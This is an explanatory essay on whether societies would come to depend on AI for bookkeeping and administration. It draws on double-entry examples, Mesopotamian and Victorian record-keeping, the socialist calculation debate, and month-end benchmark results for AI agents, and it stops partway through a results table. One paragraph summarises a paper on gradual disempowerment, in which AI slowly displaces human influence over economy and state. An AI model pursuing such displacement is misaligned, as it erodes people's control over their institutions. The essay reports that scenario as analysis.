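# Would people rely on AI for bookkeeping and administration? How dependence on automated systems arises

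## What bookkeeping and administration involve, and what it means to depend on a machine for them

Bookkeeping is the recording of every transaction an organisation makes, so that its owners, its creditors and the tax office can find out what money, debts and property it has, and check the answer. Administration is the routine work around the books: registering, scheduling, authorising, paying, filing and reporting. Clerks did this work with pen and paper, then with calculating machines, and then with software. Firms and public offices are now handing parts of it to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps, with little or no human action between steps.

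One view is that people do not need AI for this work and so need not come to rely on it. They ran empires for millennia, and banks and railways for generations, without a central AI. A central AI here means one AI system, or one supplier's system, through which most of a society's administrative work passes. Holmes recounts in *Fintech's footprint* that the friar Luca Pacioli's work on double-entry bookkeeping dates from 1494 and that mechanisation began only with a cash register in 1879, so people used the method without machines for almost four centuries. On this view, a faster way of keeping accounts does not make the slower way impossible, so AI in the office is an optional convenience.

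The opposing claim is that a society can become dependent on something it never needed. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot Eliza, made this argument about computers in a 1976 passage quoted in Carr's *Eliza's World* (2008). He wrote that the computer was "not a prerequisite to the survival of modern society" after the war, but government and business embraced it anyway, and it became essential to the survival of society "in the form that the computer itself had been instrumental in shaping". On this view, adopting a machine changes what there is to administer, and the old method would then have to handle the new load. Haldar argues in a blog post, *The Complexity Ratchet*, that without word processors Congress would probably not have bills that run to thousands of pages. *Keep The Future Human* extends the worry to AI, warning of "near total intellectual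 dependence" as human understanding of key systems withers.

Weizenbaum also admitted that it is "virtually a tautology" to say that nobody can remove a thoroughly enmeshed component without wrecking the structure. Evidence about a particular payroll system is needed to establish whether it has become that enmeshed, because his point does not settle it.

Both claims can be true, because "need" means something different in each. The historical claim is about whether another way of doing the work exists, and Weizenbaum's is about whether another way is ready. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* follows the economist Herbert Simon in treating AI models as another way to process complex information, to be studied alongside administration. If an office of clerks and an AI system can do the same job, either can in principle replace the other. That leaves open how long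 the changeover would take and what would happen to wages and invoices in the meantime.

### The parts of the work

The US Department of Commerce's *Accounting Principles and Standards Handbook* (2024) gives a usable list of the work involved, since real offices have to follow it. Its chapter on internal controls (safeguards built into the flow of work) takes its general standards from *The Green Book*, published by the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit body. The accounting work in the chapter falls into five activities.

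Recording means writing down each transaction promptly and accurately. Classifying means deciding which account it belongs to. For example, a new machine counts as property, while repairing an old one counts as an expense. Authorising means approving a transaction, which only a person acting within their authority may do. Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same transactions, such as a ledger and a bank statement, and explaining every difference. The department schedules this monthly for cash and bills payable, and yearly for inventories and fixed assets. It expects staff to find the cause of a difference and stop it from recurring. Reporting comes last, because external financial statements should wait until the reconciliations are complete. Businesses that report monthly use the term "month-end close" for the whole sequence of completing, correcting and reconciling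 the accounts.

These activities require different amounts of judgement and responsibility. Copying an amount from an invoice is almost mechanical, but classifying it may require knowing why the firm made the purchase. Authorising a payment is an exercise of power, and someone has to be accountable for it. An office can therefore automate all its recording and still have people approve every payment, so saying that it "relies on AI for its books" is not very useful without specifying which tasks it relies on AI to do.

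The department also assigns authorising, processing, recording and reviewing to different people, so that no one person controls every phase of a transaction and can make an error or commit fraud unnoticed. The rule concerns people, but an AI system that both records and reconciles an office's transactions is like a clerk checking their own work, unless the reconciliation uses a record the system did not produce.

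### One sale on credit

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into at least two accounts, as a debit in one and an equal credit in another. Debit and credit here mean only the left and right columns. A debit raises an asset such as cash, while a credit raises revenue or a debt the firm owes.

*3.5 Use Journal Entries to Record Transactions and Post to T-Accounts*, from the textbook publisher OpenStax, follows an imaginary printing firm through January 2019. On 10 January the firm does $5,500 of work for a customer who asks for a bill, and on 23 January the customer pays. The bookkeeper records both events in a journal, then copies the debit and credit from each entry into the general ledger, which keeps a running balance for every account.

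| Date | Account | Debit | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 January | Accounts receivable (what customers owe the firm) | $5,500 | |
| 10 January | Service revenue (what the firm has earned) | | $5,500 |
| 23 January | Cash | $5,500 | |
| 23 January | Accounts receivable | | $5,500 |

The firm earns the revenue on the 10th and receives the money on the 23rd. Until then, the entry under accounts receivable is the only record in the ledger that the money is still owed. Accounts receivable is the total of many individual customers' accounts, as Gagnon explains in an introductory accounting text, and a firm uses those individual accounts to tell a customer on the telephone how much they owe.

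At the end of the month the bookkeeper prepares a trial balance, which lists every balance in a debit or credit column. The two columns should add up to the same total. In OpenStax's *3.6 Prepare a Trial Balance*, each comes to $34,000. If the bookkeeper had entered the debit for the 10 January sale but forgotten the credit, the totals would be $34,000 and $28,500, and the $5,500 difference would match the missing credit. A $100 dividend listed in the wrong column puts the totals $200 apart, so a bookkeeper halves the difference and looks for that amount. Typing $5,300 instead of $3,500 puts them $1,800 apart, and a difference that divides evenly by nine suggests swapped digits.

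Now suppose that the bookkeeper enters both halves of the sale but credits the $5,500 to unearned revenue, the account for money that customers have paid in advance for work not yet done. Both columns still add up to $34,000, so the totals don't reveal the error. But recorded revenue for the month is $4,000, when the firm earned $9,500. After $3,900 of salaries and utilities, recorded profit is $100 instead of $5,600, and the firm appears to owe its customers $5,500 of work that it has already finished.

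Myers (2020), in *Study tips*, a series for trainee bookkeepers, calls this an error of principle, an entry in the wrong type of account. It is one of six kinds of error that a trial balance cannot show, and AQA's syllabus section *3.4 Verification of accounting records* lists the same six. A bookkeeper may enter a £108 sale as £810 on both sides, which leaves the bank balance and the sales figure £702 too high. A bookkeeper may also record machinery in the fixtures account, which is the wrong account but of the right type, so profit is unaffected. Myers also lists debits and credits entered the wrong way round, pairs of mistakes that cancel out, and omissions, as when someone deletes an email before processing the invoice attached to it.

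Other checks catch some of these errors. The bank statement will show £108. It will not reveal that the printing job was misclassified, because the cash arrives on the 23rd whichever account the bookkeeper credited on the 10th. To catch that error, someone has to know that the printing was finished. An omitted sales invoice may never be discovered, because few customers ask for a bill.

Software has already removed many of the arithmetical and clerical errors of hand-kept books, according to AccountingCoach's *Definition of a Trial Balance*. Most of those errors would have made the debit and credit totals unequal. Entries in the wrong account and missing transactions remain, and they leave the totals equal. Equal totals are therefore weaker evidence of good accounts in a computerised ledger than in a handwritten one, and more of the checking has to rely on sources outside the ledger, such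 as a bank statement, a stock count or a person who remembers the job.

### Reliance, dependence and lock-in

A bookkeeper who asks an AI tool to draft a single reminder letter has used it but does not yet rely on it. An office relies on a system when it regularly uses it for a task it could still do another way with modest extra work or expense. For example, if a tool that sorts each week's receipts into accounts fails, the bookkeeper can stay late on Friday to sort them. An office depends on a system when removing it would cause serious loss because no substitute is ready.

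A reliant office and a dependent one may use the same software. They differ in whether anyone still knows how the accounts fit together, whether the source documents exist outside the system, and whether the office has a fallback, meaning another way of doing the work that it keeps ready for use. How often an office uses a tool does not measure its dependence. One office may put every invoice through an AI agent and have a fallback it can get running within a few hours, while another may use a program only once a year, for a tax return that nobody on the staff can prepare without it.

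Lock-in is the state in which earlier choices make it expensive to leave a system even when a better one exists. It often accompanies dependence, but either can occur without the other. A firm that could move to a rival supplier cheaply, given six months' notice, may still suffer badly if its present system stops tomorrow. Another firm may be able to work on paper for weeks, yet find that moving ten years of records into another format would cost more than the better product saves. The main risk for a locked-in customer is price, since the supplier can raise its charges until leaving becomes cheaper than staying. Times Higher Education's *Replaced by bots?* predicts this for both universities and companies, arguing that AI services are almost free now and that institutions that depend on them for core processes should expect large price increases once investors want a return. The forecast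 is plausible, though competition among suppliers would hold prices down wherever customers can move easily.

### One central AI or many tools

A society can come to depend on AI for its administration without having one central system. A thousand firms can each buy a different tool, each for sensible reasons, and each stop maintaining a way to do the work without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about human influence in general. Much writing on AI safety concerns a sudden AI takeover, but this paper describes a slow process in which AI replaces human labour and thought across the economy, culture and the state, and so weakens controls such as voting and consumer choice. The argument is theoretical and concerns influence more than bookkeeping. Societies have managed without a central AI system and nothing obliges them to install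 one now, but if the paper is right, that is less reassuring than it sounds.

Whether firms use separate tools or share one system still affects how much harm a failure does. If one firm's tool breaks, the firm can hire bookkeepers as usual, and its competitors can serve its customers in the meantime. If a system that everyone uses breaks, all firms need to hire from the same pool of bookkeepers at the same time. Tools sold under different brands can still carry this risk, because if most of them run on one supplier's model, that model is in effect a central AI.

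### Withdrawal cost

Withdrawal cost puts a number on dependence. It is what an organisation or a society loses if it has to do without a system:

W = vT + S

Here v is the daily value of the work that stops, T is the number of days until a substitute is running, and S is the cost of the substitute.

Suppose a firm automates its billing and saves $400,000 a year compared with employing clerks. Some years later, it loses the system overnight. No one left at the firm knows the price lists, and hiring and training new staff takes 90 days and costs $250,000. During that time, $100,000 of bills go unsent each day, which delays $9 million of billing, more than 22 times the yearly saving.

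Customers still owe the money that is held up, and if the firm has a record of the work, it can bill them later. The firm then loses only the cost of the delay, such as interest on a loan to cover the gap. Only that cost and any income that never arrives belong in v, so the same stoppage can produce very different results. The table is based on a firm that borrows at 8 per cent a year and sends out the whole backlog on day 90, so that the average bill goes out 45 days late.

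| What happens to the $9 million | vT | W (with S = $250,000) | W in years of saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it arrives, late | $89,000 | $339,000 | 0.8 |
| 5 per cent never arrives, the rest is late | $534,000 | $784,000 | 2.0 |
| None of it arrives | $9,000,000 | $9,250,000 | 23 |

The bottom row would be right for a firm whose billing system held the only record of who had bought what. The top row is probably too optimistic. Customers keep paying old invoices for a few weeks, but after that the firm has to pay wages with little money coming in, and if it cannot borrow, it may fail while its customers owe it millions. A day without billing costs more in the third month than in the first week, so v is at best an average over the stoppage.

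A fallback shortens T. If the firm had kept two clerks in practice at billing by hand, with a price list on paper, and had resumed billing in three days, the delay would have cost about $100 in interest. A firm that can recover that quickly relies on its billing system, while one that needs 90 days depends on it. The two might report almost the same saving until the system fails.

The $400,000 saving comes from comparing automated billing with a working office of clerks. The withdrawal cost, W, comes from comparing automated billing with no billing at all, since the clerks do not return when the machine stops. An accountant could record the exact saving for ten years and learn nothing about T. Even a ruinous W would not show that the firm was wrong to automate, or that it had ever needed to. Offices did their administration by hand for a long time, so a substitute is possible, but that history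 does not show how many days an office that has given up the practice would take to get one running.

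## How large societies kept records and coordinated before computers

States kept detailed accounts four thousand years ago. The Third Dynasty of Ur ruled southern Mesopotamia, now southern Iraq, from about 2110 to 2003 BC, and its scribes recorded the state's business on clay tablets. *Archives and Bookkeeping in Southern Mesopotamia during the Ur III period* estimates that collections around the world hold about 120,000 of these tablets, besides an unknown number in the Iraq Museum. That is about three for every day of the dynasty, not counting tablets that broke or are still buried.

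Some Sumerian tablets come from Puzrish-Dagan, a state bureau that took in livestock and sent it out. The Science Museum of Minnesota's *Counting Sheep in Sumer* describes how the records worked. A scribe wrote down the animals, then who had done what with them, then the date, and often added a summary on the tablet's left edge. From time to time, officials gathered the small tablets in each bureau and copied them onto a large one, which balanced what had come in against what had gone out. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Cuneiform tablet* is one of these balanced accounts, from about 2039 BC. It is ten centimetres tall and lists the sheep, ewes and goats that passed through the account of someone named Dugga. An overseer could use a tablet like this to work out how many animals Dugga should have left, then count them.

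The archive from the city of Umma records almost nothing about ordinary people's lives except debits and credits in units of assigned work, according to *An Interdisciplinary Overview of a Mesopotamian City and its Hinterlands*. The provinces owed the crown a rotating tax in barley, livestock, goods and labour, which Notizia (2022), in *Institutional Lending Practices in the Ur III Period (ca. 2110–2003 BC)*, calls potentially very burdensome. The tax disappears from the Puzrish-Dagan tablets early in the reign of the last king, when provinces were breaking away. The accounts showed what a province owed, but they didn't help the crown collect it once the governors stopped obeying.

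Scribes with clay tablets were enough to administer a state of several provinces. But the crown they worked for took much of its income in sheep and compulsory labour. A modern bank has to handle far more transactions, and its customers can switch to another bank.

### The London Bankers' Clearing House

In eighteenth-century London, each bank employed a "walk clerk", who toured the other banks to collect cash for cheques drawn on them and carried it back through the streets. Communications of the ACM's *Victorian Data Processing* recounts that around 1770 the walk clerks agreed among themselves to meet at the Five Bells, a pub in Lombard Street, instead of walking to each bank. In the early 1800s the banks' owners formalized the arrangement as the Bankers' Clearing House.

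Meeting in one room saved the clerks' legs, and it also allowed the banks to pay each other much less often. Suppose that four banks hold cheques on one another at the end of a day, in thousands of pounds:

| | owes A | owes B | owes C | owes D | Total it owes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank A | | 30 | 25 | 20 | 75 |
| Bank B | 35 | | 30 | 25 | 90 |
| Bank C | 20 | 25 | | 20 | 65 |
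| Bank D | 25 | 20 | 25 | | 70 |
| Total due to it | 80 | 75 | 80 | 65 | 300 |

If every bank pays every other bank in full, they make 12 payments totalling £300,000. If each pair of banks settles only the difference between what they owe each other, they make six payments of £5,000, or £30,000 in all. If all four settle with the clearing house, each pays or receives only the difference between the total it owes and the total it is owed. Bank B pays in £15,000 and Bank D pays in £5,000, then Bank C takes out £15,000 and Bank A takes out £5,000. These four payments require only £20,000 in notes.

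A clearing house saves more payments as the number of banks grows. Among 26 banks, there could be up to 650 payments if each bank paid every other bank in full, 325 if each pair settled only the difference, and 26 if each bank settled its net balance with a clearing house.

In the example, the notes come to a fifteenth of the debts, which is close to the real figure. Econlib's *The Clearing-House System*, a chapter from the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1875 book on money, puts the average debts in 1839 at about £3 million a day, which the banks settled with £200,000 in notes and £20 in coin. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, pointed out that even the notes were unnecessary if every bank kept an account at the Bank of England. The banks took up his idea in 1850, and by 1875 they were settling nearly £20 million a day with entries in a ledger.

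The system had a built-in check. Clerks at the presenting bank listed each parcel of cheques in one book, and clerks at the paying bank listed it in another. At the end of the day, the superintendents added up what all the banks owed and what they were all due. The two totals had to match, since every penny due to one bank was owed by another. This check was closer to reconciliation than a trial balance is, because two banks with opposite interests kept the two records. Equal totals could not reveal a forged cheque, so staff at the paying bank examined each cheque and could usually return a bad one the same day. In New York, which opened its own clearing house in 1853, a clerk whose error went unfound for an hour was fined two or three dollars, and the fine doubled and then quadrupled if the error remained unfound.

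About 200 clerks worked at the London house by 1868, according to the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly in a talk printed in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2006). Jevons visited and thought the room too small for the work. Clerks added columns under time pressure in bad air while others shouted corrections across the room, and he wrote that "brain disease is occasionally the consequence". Only 26 banks belonged, and smaller London banks had to use a member as their agent or go without.

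Some of this was bad organisation. The New York clearing house served more than 50 banks, each with one clerk seated inside an oval table about 70 feet long and another standing outside it. At a signal, the outer clerks all stepped forward one place, handed over their cheques, and stepped again, returning to their starting places in about six minutes. They did this without machines, so the London clearing house had probably not reached the limit of what clerks could do with paper.

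### The Railway Clearing House

Britain's early railways belonged to many separate companies. A passenger from London to Aberdeen had to change trains nine times, by Campbell-Kelly's account, and porters had to move goods from one company's wagons to the next's. Passengers and merchants wanted through journeys, so the companies had to share the revenue. Railway Wonders of the World's *The Railway Clearing House*, written in the 1930s, describes how nine companies set up the Clearing House for this purpose in January 1842, with a staff of four, on the model of the bankers' clearing house.

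The railway sums were harder than the bankers' sums. For example, a load might travel 100 miles from Bristol to Southampton over the lines of three companies, for a charge of £10. The first and last companies each get £1.17 (in decimal money) for handling the load at their own stations. The three then divide the other £7.67 by distance. The London, Midland and Scottish (LMS) gets 77p for 10 miles, the Somerset and Dorset Joint gets £2.30 for 30 miles, and the Southern gets £4.60 for 60 miles. If the sender paid £5 at Bristol and the receiver paid £5 at Southampton, the LMS holds £5 but has earned only £1.93, so it owes £2.30 to the Somerset and Dorset and 77p to the Southern, a total of £3.07.

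The stations at both ends of a journey sent in separate accounts of the same goods so that the claims could be checked, and the companies' audit offices settled any differences by letter. For passengers, ticket collectors posted the used tickets to London every month. Clerks sorted them and compared them with the sales each company had reported, so a company couldn't quietly keep the whole fare. Other employees, called number-takers, stood at the junctions and wrote down the number of every carriage and wagon that crossed from one company's line to another's.

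The Railway Clearing House had 2,000 clerks by 1900, according to Turnip Rail's *Spotlight on Railway Clearing House* (2010). Campbell-Kelly's talk gives "something like 200", which looks much too low for an office that sorted the country's through tickets by hand.

Even with that many clerks, the House relied partly on approximation. By the 1930s it handled as many as three million goods transactions every half-year. About three quarters of them were small, and the House pooled these and divided the total by a formula. When passengers between two stations had spent £3 or less in a month, the clerks used proportions from four sample months instead of working out the division for that month. For parcels that came by post, the Post Office listed postage in detail for one week in each quarter. The House divided larger goods accounts exactly only in June and December, with provisional payments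 every month until then. Clerks were able to handle railway accounts by hand partly because the House accepted approximate and late results.

In the early years of the Railway Clearing House, some companies were slow to pay what they owed, until Parliament gave it the right to sue them in 1850. The accounts of wagon movements were accurate, but for decades wagons usually went home empty after delivering their loads. A company might hand over a string of another company's empty wagons at a junction and collect a string of its own. Some of the larger companies began to share wagons earlier, but all of them did so only when the First World War forced them to, in January 1917.

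The war also showed how much of the work existed only because there were so many companies. The government took control of the railways and stopped dividing receipts among them, though trains still ran and passengers still bought tickets. The Minister of Transport, Eric Geddes, told Parliament that this had freed a large number of men for other duties (Hansard, *Railway Clearing House*). A society could sometimes do without an administrative system by removing the need for it, rather than finding another way to do the same work.

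### Offices with hundreds of clerks

The two clearing houses were part of a wider growth in the size of offices. Campbell-Kelly explains that an insurance office of the 1820s typically had fewer than a dozen clerks, each of whom could take an application through every stage. By 1890 the Post Office Savings Bank employed 1,800 clerical staff. He attributes the growth to millions of very small transactions by working-class people, who now had a little money for savings, insurance and travel.

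The Prudential insurance company sold burial insurance for a penny or two a week, and by 1880 it had about a million policies in force. It managed this by dividing the work, with some clerks doing only ledgers and others only claims or letters. One division of 110 people only copied documents, and many of its clerks were 14-year-old school leavers. The General Register Office divided the work of the British census similarly. One group of clerks made a summary sheet for each of several thousand districts, and others combined the sheets in further stages until they had national tables.

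Campbell-Kelly admires how robust these offices were and remarks that the Savings Bank never had a "systems crash". This is plausible, because when one clerk falls ill the others can carry on, whereas a fault in a central computer can stop everyone at once. But historians tend to write about the offices that lasted, and an office can also fail slowly by falling further behind every month.

### The American censuses of 1880 and 1890

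The United States census counts the population every ten years, and the clerks who turned the returns into tables fell behind. Robertson, in *Data processing*, describes tabulation as sorting returns into categories, counting how many fall into each, and recording the numbers. The categories can combine several answers, such as age, sex and place of birth, so the work grows with the number of questions as well as the population.

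By 1870, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*, hand counting the census had become too expensive and inaccurate. Charles Seaton, later superintendent of the census, built a device that held several tally sheets close together so that clerks could fill them in faster. Even so, the final tables from the 1880 census were not ready until 1887. The population grew from about 50 million in 1880 to nearly 63 million in 1890. Even without any new questions, the same number of clerks working at the same rate would have needed almost nine years to process the 1890 returns, finishing shortly before the next census.

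In 1888, the census office held a contest to find a faster way to process returns, testing the entries on old ones from St Louis. Herman Hollerith, a former employee of the office, won with a method that recorded each person's answers as holes in a card. In his tabulator, metal pins passed through the holes into small wells of mercury, completing electrical circuits that moved the counting dials. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* gives the contestants' times.

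| Hours taken | First rival | Second rival | Hollerith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transferring the data from the returns | 144.5 | 100.5 | 72.5 |
| Preparing it for tabulation | 44.5 | 55.5 | 5.5 |
| Total | 189 | 156 | 78 |

Hollerith's machine was eight to ten times as fast at the second stage but only about twice as fast as the better rival overall, because people still had to punch the cards. The census itself also needed hundreds of clerks for this work. The Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* explains that clerks punched most of the holes in 60 million cards one at a time. At the Census Bureau's figure of 500 cards a day, this would take 120,000 days of work, or 400 clerks working 300 days each. An experienced clerk could put 80 cards a minute through the tabulator, so five clerks could run all 60 million through once in a year.

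The Hollerith tabulator had problems at first. Early cards fell apart and clogged the machine's mercury, and clerks put cards in upside down until the census office began cutting off one corner of each, according to *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024), by Washington's public broadcaster WETA. Clerks ran each card twice to check the count.

The Library of Congress' *The Birth of Data* credits the tabulating machines used in the 1890 census with doing in one year what would have taken nearly ten by hand. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports that the office finished publishing the 1890 results 18 months sooner than it had finished those of 1880, though it had collected more data. The first figure covers only the counting, while the second includes the time needed to prepare and print 25 volumes. The ten years is a guess, because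 nobody tabulated the 1890 census by hand. Hand counting was too slow only for the money and staff the office had, and it could have hired more clerks. But with the machines it finished the count months early and far under budget, so it had little reason to hire more clerks and count by hand.

The office rented Hollerith's tabulators at $3 a day each. For the 1900 census, Hollerith raised the rent to what the Bureau calls an "intolerably high level", so the Bureau had its own employees develop a replacement. This ended its dependence on Hollerith, but it still relied on machines. Ten years after the first electric count, going back to tally sheets was apparently not a serious option, and the Bureau kept using improved punched-card machines until computers replaced them in the 1950s.

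Railways soon began using Hollerith's machines too. Gwynne (2021) notes in *A long engagement* that the New York Central Railroad adopted them in 1895 for nearly four million waybills (the papers that accompany freight) a year. The Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway became the machines' first major British business customer in 1905, and used them to compile some 3,000 drivers' reports a day. In 1907, a writer in the Great Western Railway's magazine still maintained that railway accounts did not lend themselves to labour-saving devices, but the company had its own machines by 1913.

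Paper records were vulnerable to fire. In January 1921, a fire in the basement of the Department of Commerce destroyed or badly damaged most of the original 1890 census returns.

### Whether coordination needs a centre

Each clearing house added up what its members owed each other, but it did not decide who should lend money or where trains should run. The kings of Ur, by contrast, used their accounts to direct labour and goods. Twentieth-century economists argued about whether a modern state could direct a whole economy in this way, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) summarise the debate and reconsider it in light of AI.

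Ludwig von Mises began the socialist calculation debate in 1920 by arguing that if the state owns all the factories, mines and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without prices, a planner cannot tell which use of them is best. If a bridge can be built with more steel and less labour, or the reverse, the planner can count the tons and the hours, but cannot tell which bridge costs less without knowing what the steel and labour would be worth elsewhere.

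Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's scheme, the board guesses initial prices and tells factory managers to treat them as fixed. It then raises the price of steel if steel runs short and lowers the price if steel piles up in warehouses. The board doesn't have to understand every factory, because it can tell from shortages and surpluses which prices are wrong. The argument is that a board can find prices by trial and error, as a market does.

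Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central planning board would never have the knowledge it needed. Much of what matters in an economy is local and temporary. One person knows of a lorry about to travel half empty, and another knows of spare stock that could fill a gap in supply. Some of this knowledge is skill that people can't put into words. By the time anyone had written the rest down and sent it to the capital, it would be out of date. Prices let people act on this knowledge anyway. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

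Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group prices with government statistics and bureaucratic categories. All three compress a mass of detail into something people can use, and lose information in the process. The price of coal, for example, may leave out the harm done by carbon emissions unless a state adds it through a tax. The Umma accounts also lost information when they reduced a person to days of work owed. Hayek's argument shows that prices carry knowledge a planner lacks, but not that they carry everything that matters.

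The handling of empty wagons on British railways gives some support to each side. A goods agent who could see an empty wagon and a waiting load had the kind of knowledge Hayek described, and the ownership rules often stopped him from using it. When the companies agreed to let anyone load any wagon, local people made the decisions, but the scheme needed a central office to keep it fair. The Clearing House collected the counts from every junction and, every three days, told companies that had gained wagons how many to send back.

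Lange returned to the argument at the end of his life, in *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967. His critics had doubted that a board could solve the enormous set of equations that describes an economy. He replied that an electronic computer would do it in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He conceded that some problems might be too large for any computer, and that planners would still need markets for those. His reply deals with calculation, but Hayek's main complaint was about where the figures in the equations would come from, and a faster computer does not collect local facts such as which lorry is half empty.

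### What AI adds to the dispute

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both obstacles. AI can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, by reading documents, monitoring sensors and learning from records of how skilled people work. It can also process far more of it than a group of managers can. Walmart's head office, with detailed records from every till, may now know more about a town's taste in ice cream than the local shopkeeper.

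Their model makes the argument precise. Imagine a chain of cafés. Each manager can put effort into the business, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The model asks who should own the ovens and premises, the manager or headquarters. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés, which multiplies the value of the manager's extra effort by a factor λ. A manager who owns the café works harder for another reason, since the effort would still pay off if the two sides fell out. The model calls the share of the value that the manager could get alone α. With two cafés, central ownership produces more in total whenever

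λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager alone could get a fifth of the value (α = 0.2), central ownership is better whenever coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 1.6. It can sometimes be better below that level too.

This assumes that headquarters can obtain the manager's knowledge. If it cannot, the model gives Hayek's result, and total output is higher when the managers own the cafés. The formula also assumes that headquarters can keep up with every café. If it can handle only K out of N, the condition becomes

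λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only ten needs λ above 12, which is hard to imagine. If AI lets it handle all 100, λ only has to exceed about 1.2. Large gains in processing can therefore change the outcome even if coordination is no more valuable than before.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mainly from shops. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to call in extra staff. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite, and central managers decided what each one would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also list forces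 against centralization. Some knowledge is too rare to learn from data, some decisions must be made too quickly to send a signal to a distant computer, and laws may require a human to decide.

The retail evidence fits the chapter's theory, but it also fits other explanations, including the wave of private equity takeovers the chapter describes. The evidence also comes from firms operating in a market. Walmart can plan centrally because it knows what lorries, shelves and labour cost, and it knows this because other firms bid for them. A single AI planner that owned everything would have no such bids to use. The model is a reply to Hayek, but it contains no market for machines or factories, so it doesn't answer Mises's objection. The chapter makes a good case that AI will allow larger firms with less freedom for local managers, but a much weaker case for running a whole economy centrally.

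For bookkeeping and administration, clearing houses are the more useful precedent. They centralised the record of who owed what and left decisions to their members. AI could be used in the same limited way, as a shared system for records and settlement. A society might then depend heavily on a central system for its accounts without having a central planner.

### Hand methods and present volumes

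People have run large, complicated systems without AI, and mostly without any machine. Clerks with pens settled nearly £20 million a day between the banks and kept a million insurance policies up to date. Clearing a cheque in the 1980s still followed much the same steps as it had a century earlier, although a computer had replaced the clerks.

In the 1960s, American banks introduced machines that could read cheques. According to Communications of the ACM, people said at the time that without automation, millions of ordinary Americans could not have had cheque accounts. Campbell-Kelly thinks computers chiefly make it affordable to process ever smaller transactions. Victorian offices could also handle tiny sums, as the Prudential's penny premiums show, but the Prudential had 14-year-olds to do the copying, at wages that few people in a rich country would now accept. An office that returned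 to the old methods would have to pay modern salaries, and the people it hired as copyists would be unavailable for other jobs.

Clerks can manage occasional tasks more easily than daily ones. Punching a card by hand for each of the 331 million people in the 2020 American census would take about 2,200 clerks working for a year, which a rich government could afford once a decade. Payments come every day, so clerks who process only half of Monday's payments start Tuesday behind. Wall Street's back offices fell behind in much the same way in the late 1960s, when they couldn't process paperwork as fast as shares were traded. The Victorian offices never had to handle a modern day's payments, and if Weizenbaum was right about the computer, the number of payments grew partly because machines were available to process them.

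## How well AI systems do bookkeeping and administrative work

Ordinary accounting software has added up columns and copied journal entries into ledgers for decades. Developers now want AI agents to do the work that still needs a person, such as reading an invoice, deciding which account it belongs to, and explaining why two records differ. In tests published by summer 2026, the best AI models classified most transactions correctly but rarely finished a hard month-end task without a mistake.

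### How an agent closes the month

An AI agent is usually a language model running in a loop. The model receives an instruction, such as "reconcile the December bank account", and a list of tools. It requests a tool, perhaps to open a spreadsheet, and a program runs the tool and returns the result. This repeats until the model produces an answer. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave models 91 tools for reading files and mail, editing spreadsheets, running code and using accounting software, and allowed up to 500 steps per task.

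Suppose an agent closes the January books of a firm that paid $12,000 that month for a calendar year's insurance. The agent has to find the invoice, read the amount and the dates of cover, and classify the payment. At the end of January, eleven months of cover remain, so $1,000 is an expense and the other $11,000 is an asset, which becomes an expense at $1,000 a month. The agent then posts these entries, compares the cash account with the bank statement, and reports the month's profit.

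An error can enter at any of these steps. The agent may misread a digit or miss the page with the dates on it. If it records the whole $12,000 as an expense, January's profit is $11,000 too low and the profit in each later month is $1,000 too high. The cash account still agrees with the bank statement, because $12,000 did leave the bank. February starts from January's closing balances, so the asset is missing there too. An agent that uses past entries as a guide may also repeat the mistake with next year's bill. This error corrects itself by December, but many don't. For example, if the agent records a supplier's invoice twice, the books show a debt that the firm doesn't owe, and it stays there until someone removes it.

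Some systems divide the work of closing the books among several agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes one with separate agents for accruals (costs a firm has incurred but not yet recorded), fixed assets, and invoices between companies in the same group. Its developers claim that it processes journal entries 70 per cent faster. OpenAI's *Building an AI native finance function* describes a more ambitious goal, a "zero-day close", in which managers can see reconciled accounts at any time. Neither source is an independent test of whether the accounts are right.

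### Hard tasks from the month-end close

APEX-Accounting is one of the newest tests of this work. The company Mercor built it with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent, so the test is not fully independent of the industry. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set at month-end in ten invented companies. In a typical task, the model must find and read seven or eight files. A separate AI model marked each answer against about 14 criteria, and its marks agreed with human experts' marks 97 per cent of the time.

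Benchek and colleagues ran nine models on every task eight times. These are the results for the top three, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI:

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully right on one run | Fully right at least once in eight runs | Fully right on all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 20.1 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 21.5 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
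| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5 per cent | 8.4 per cent | 17.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent |

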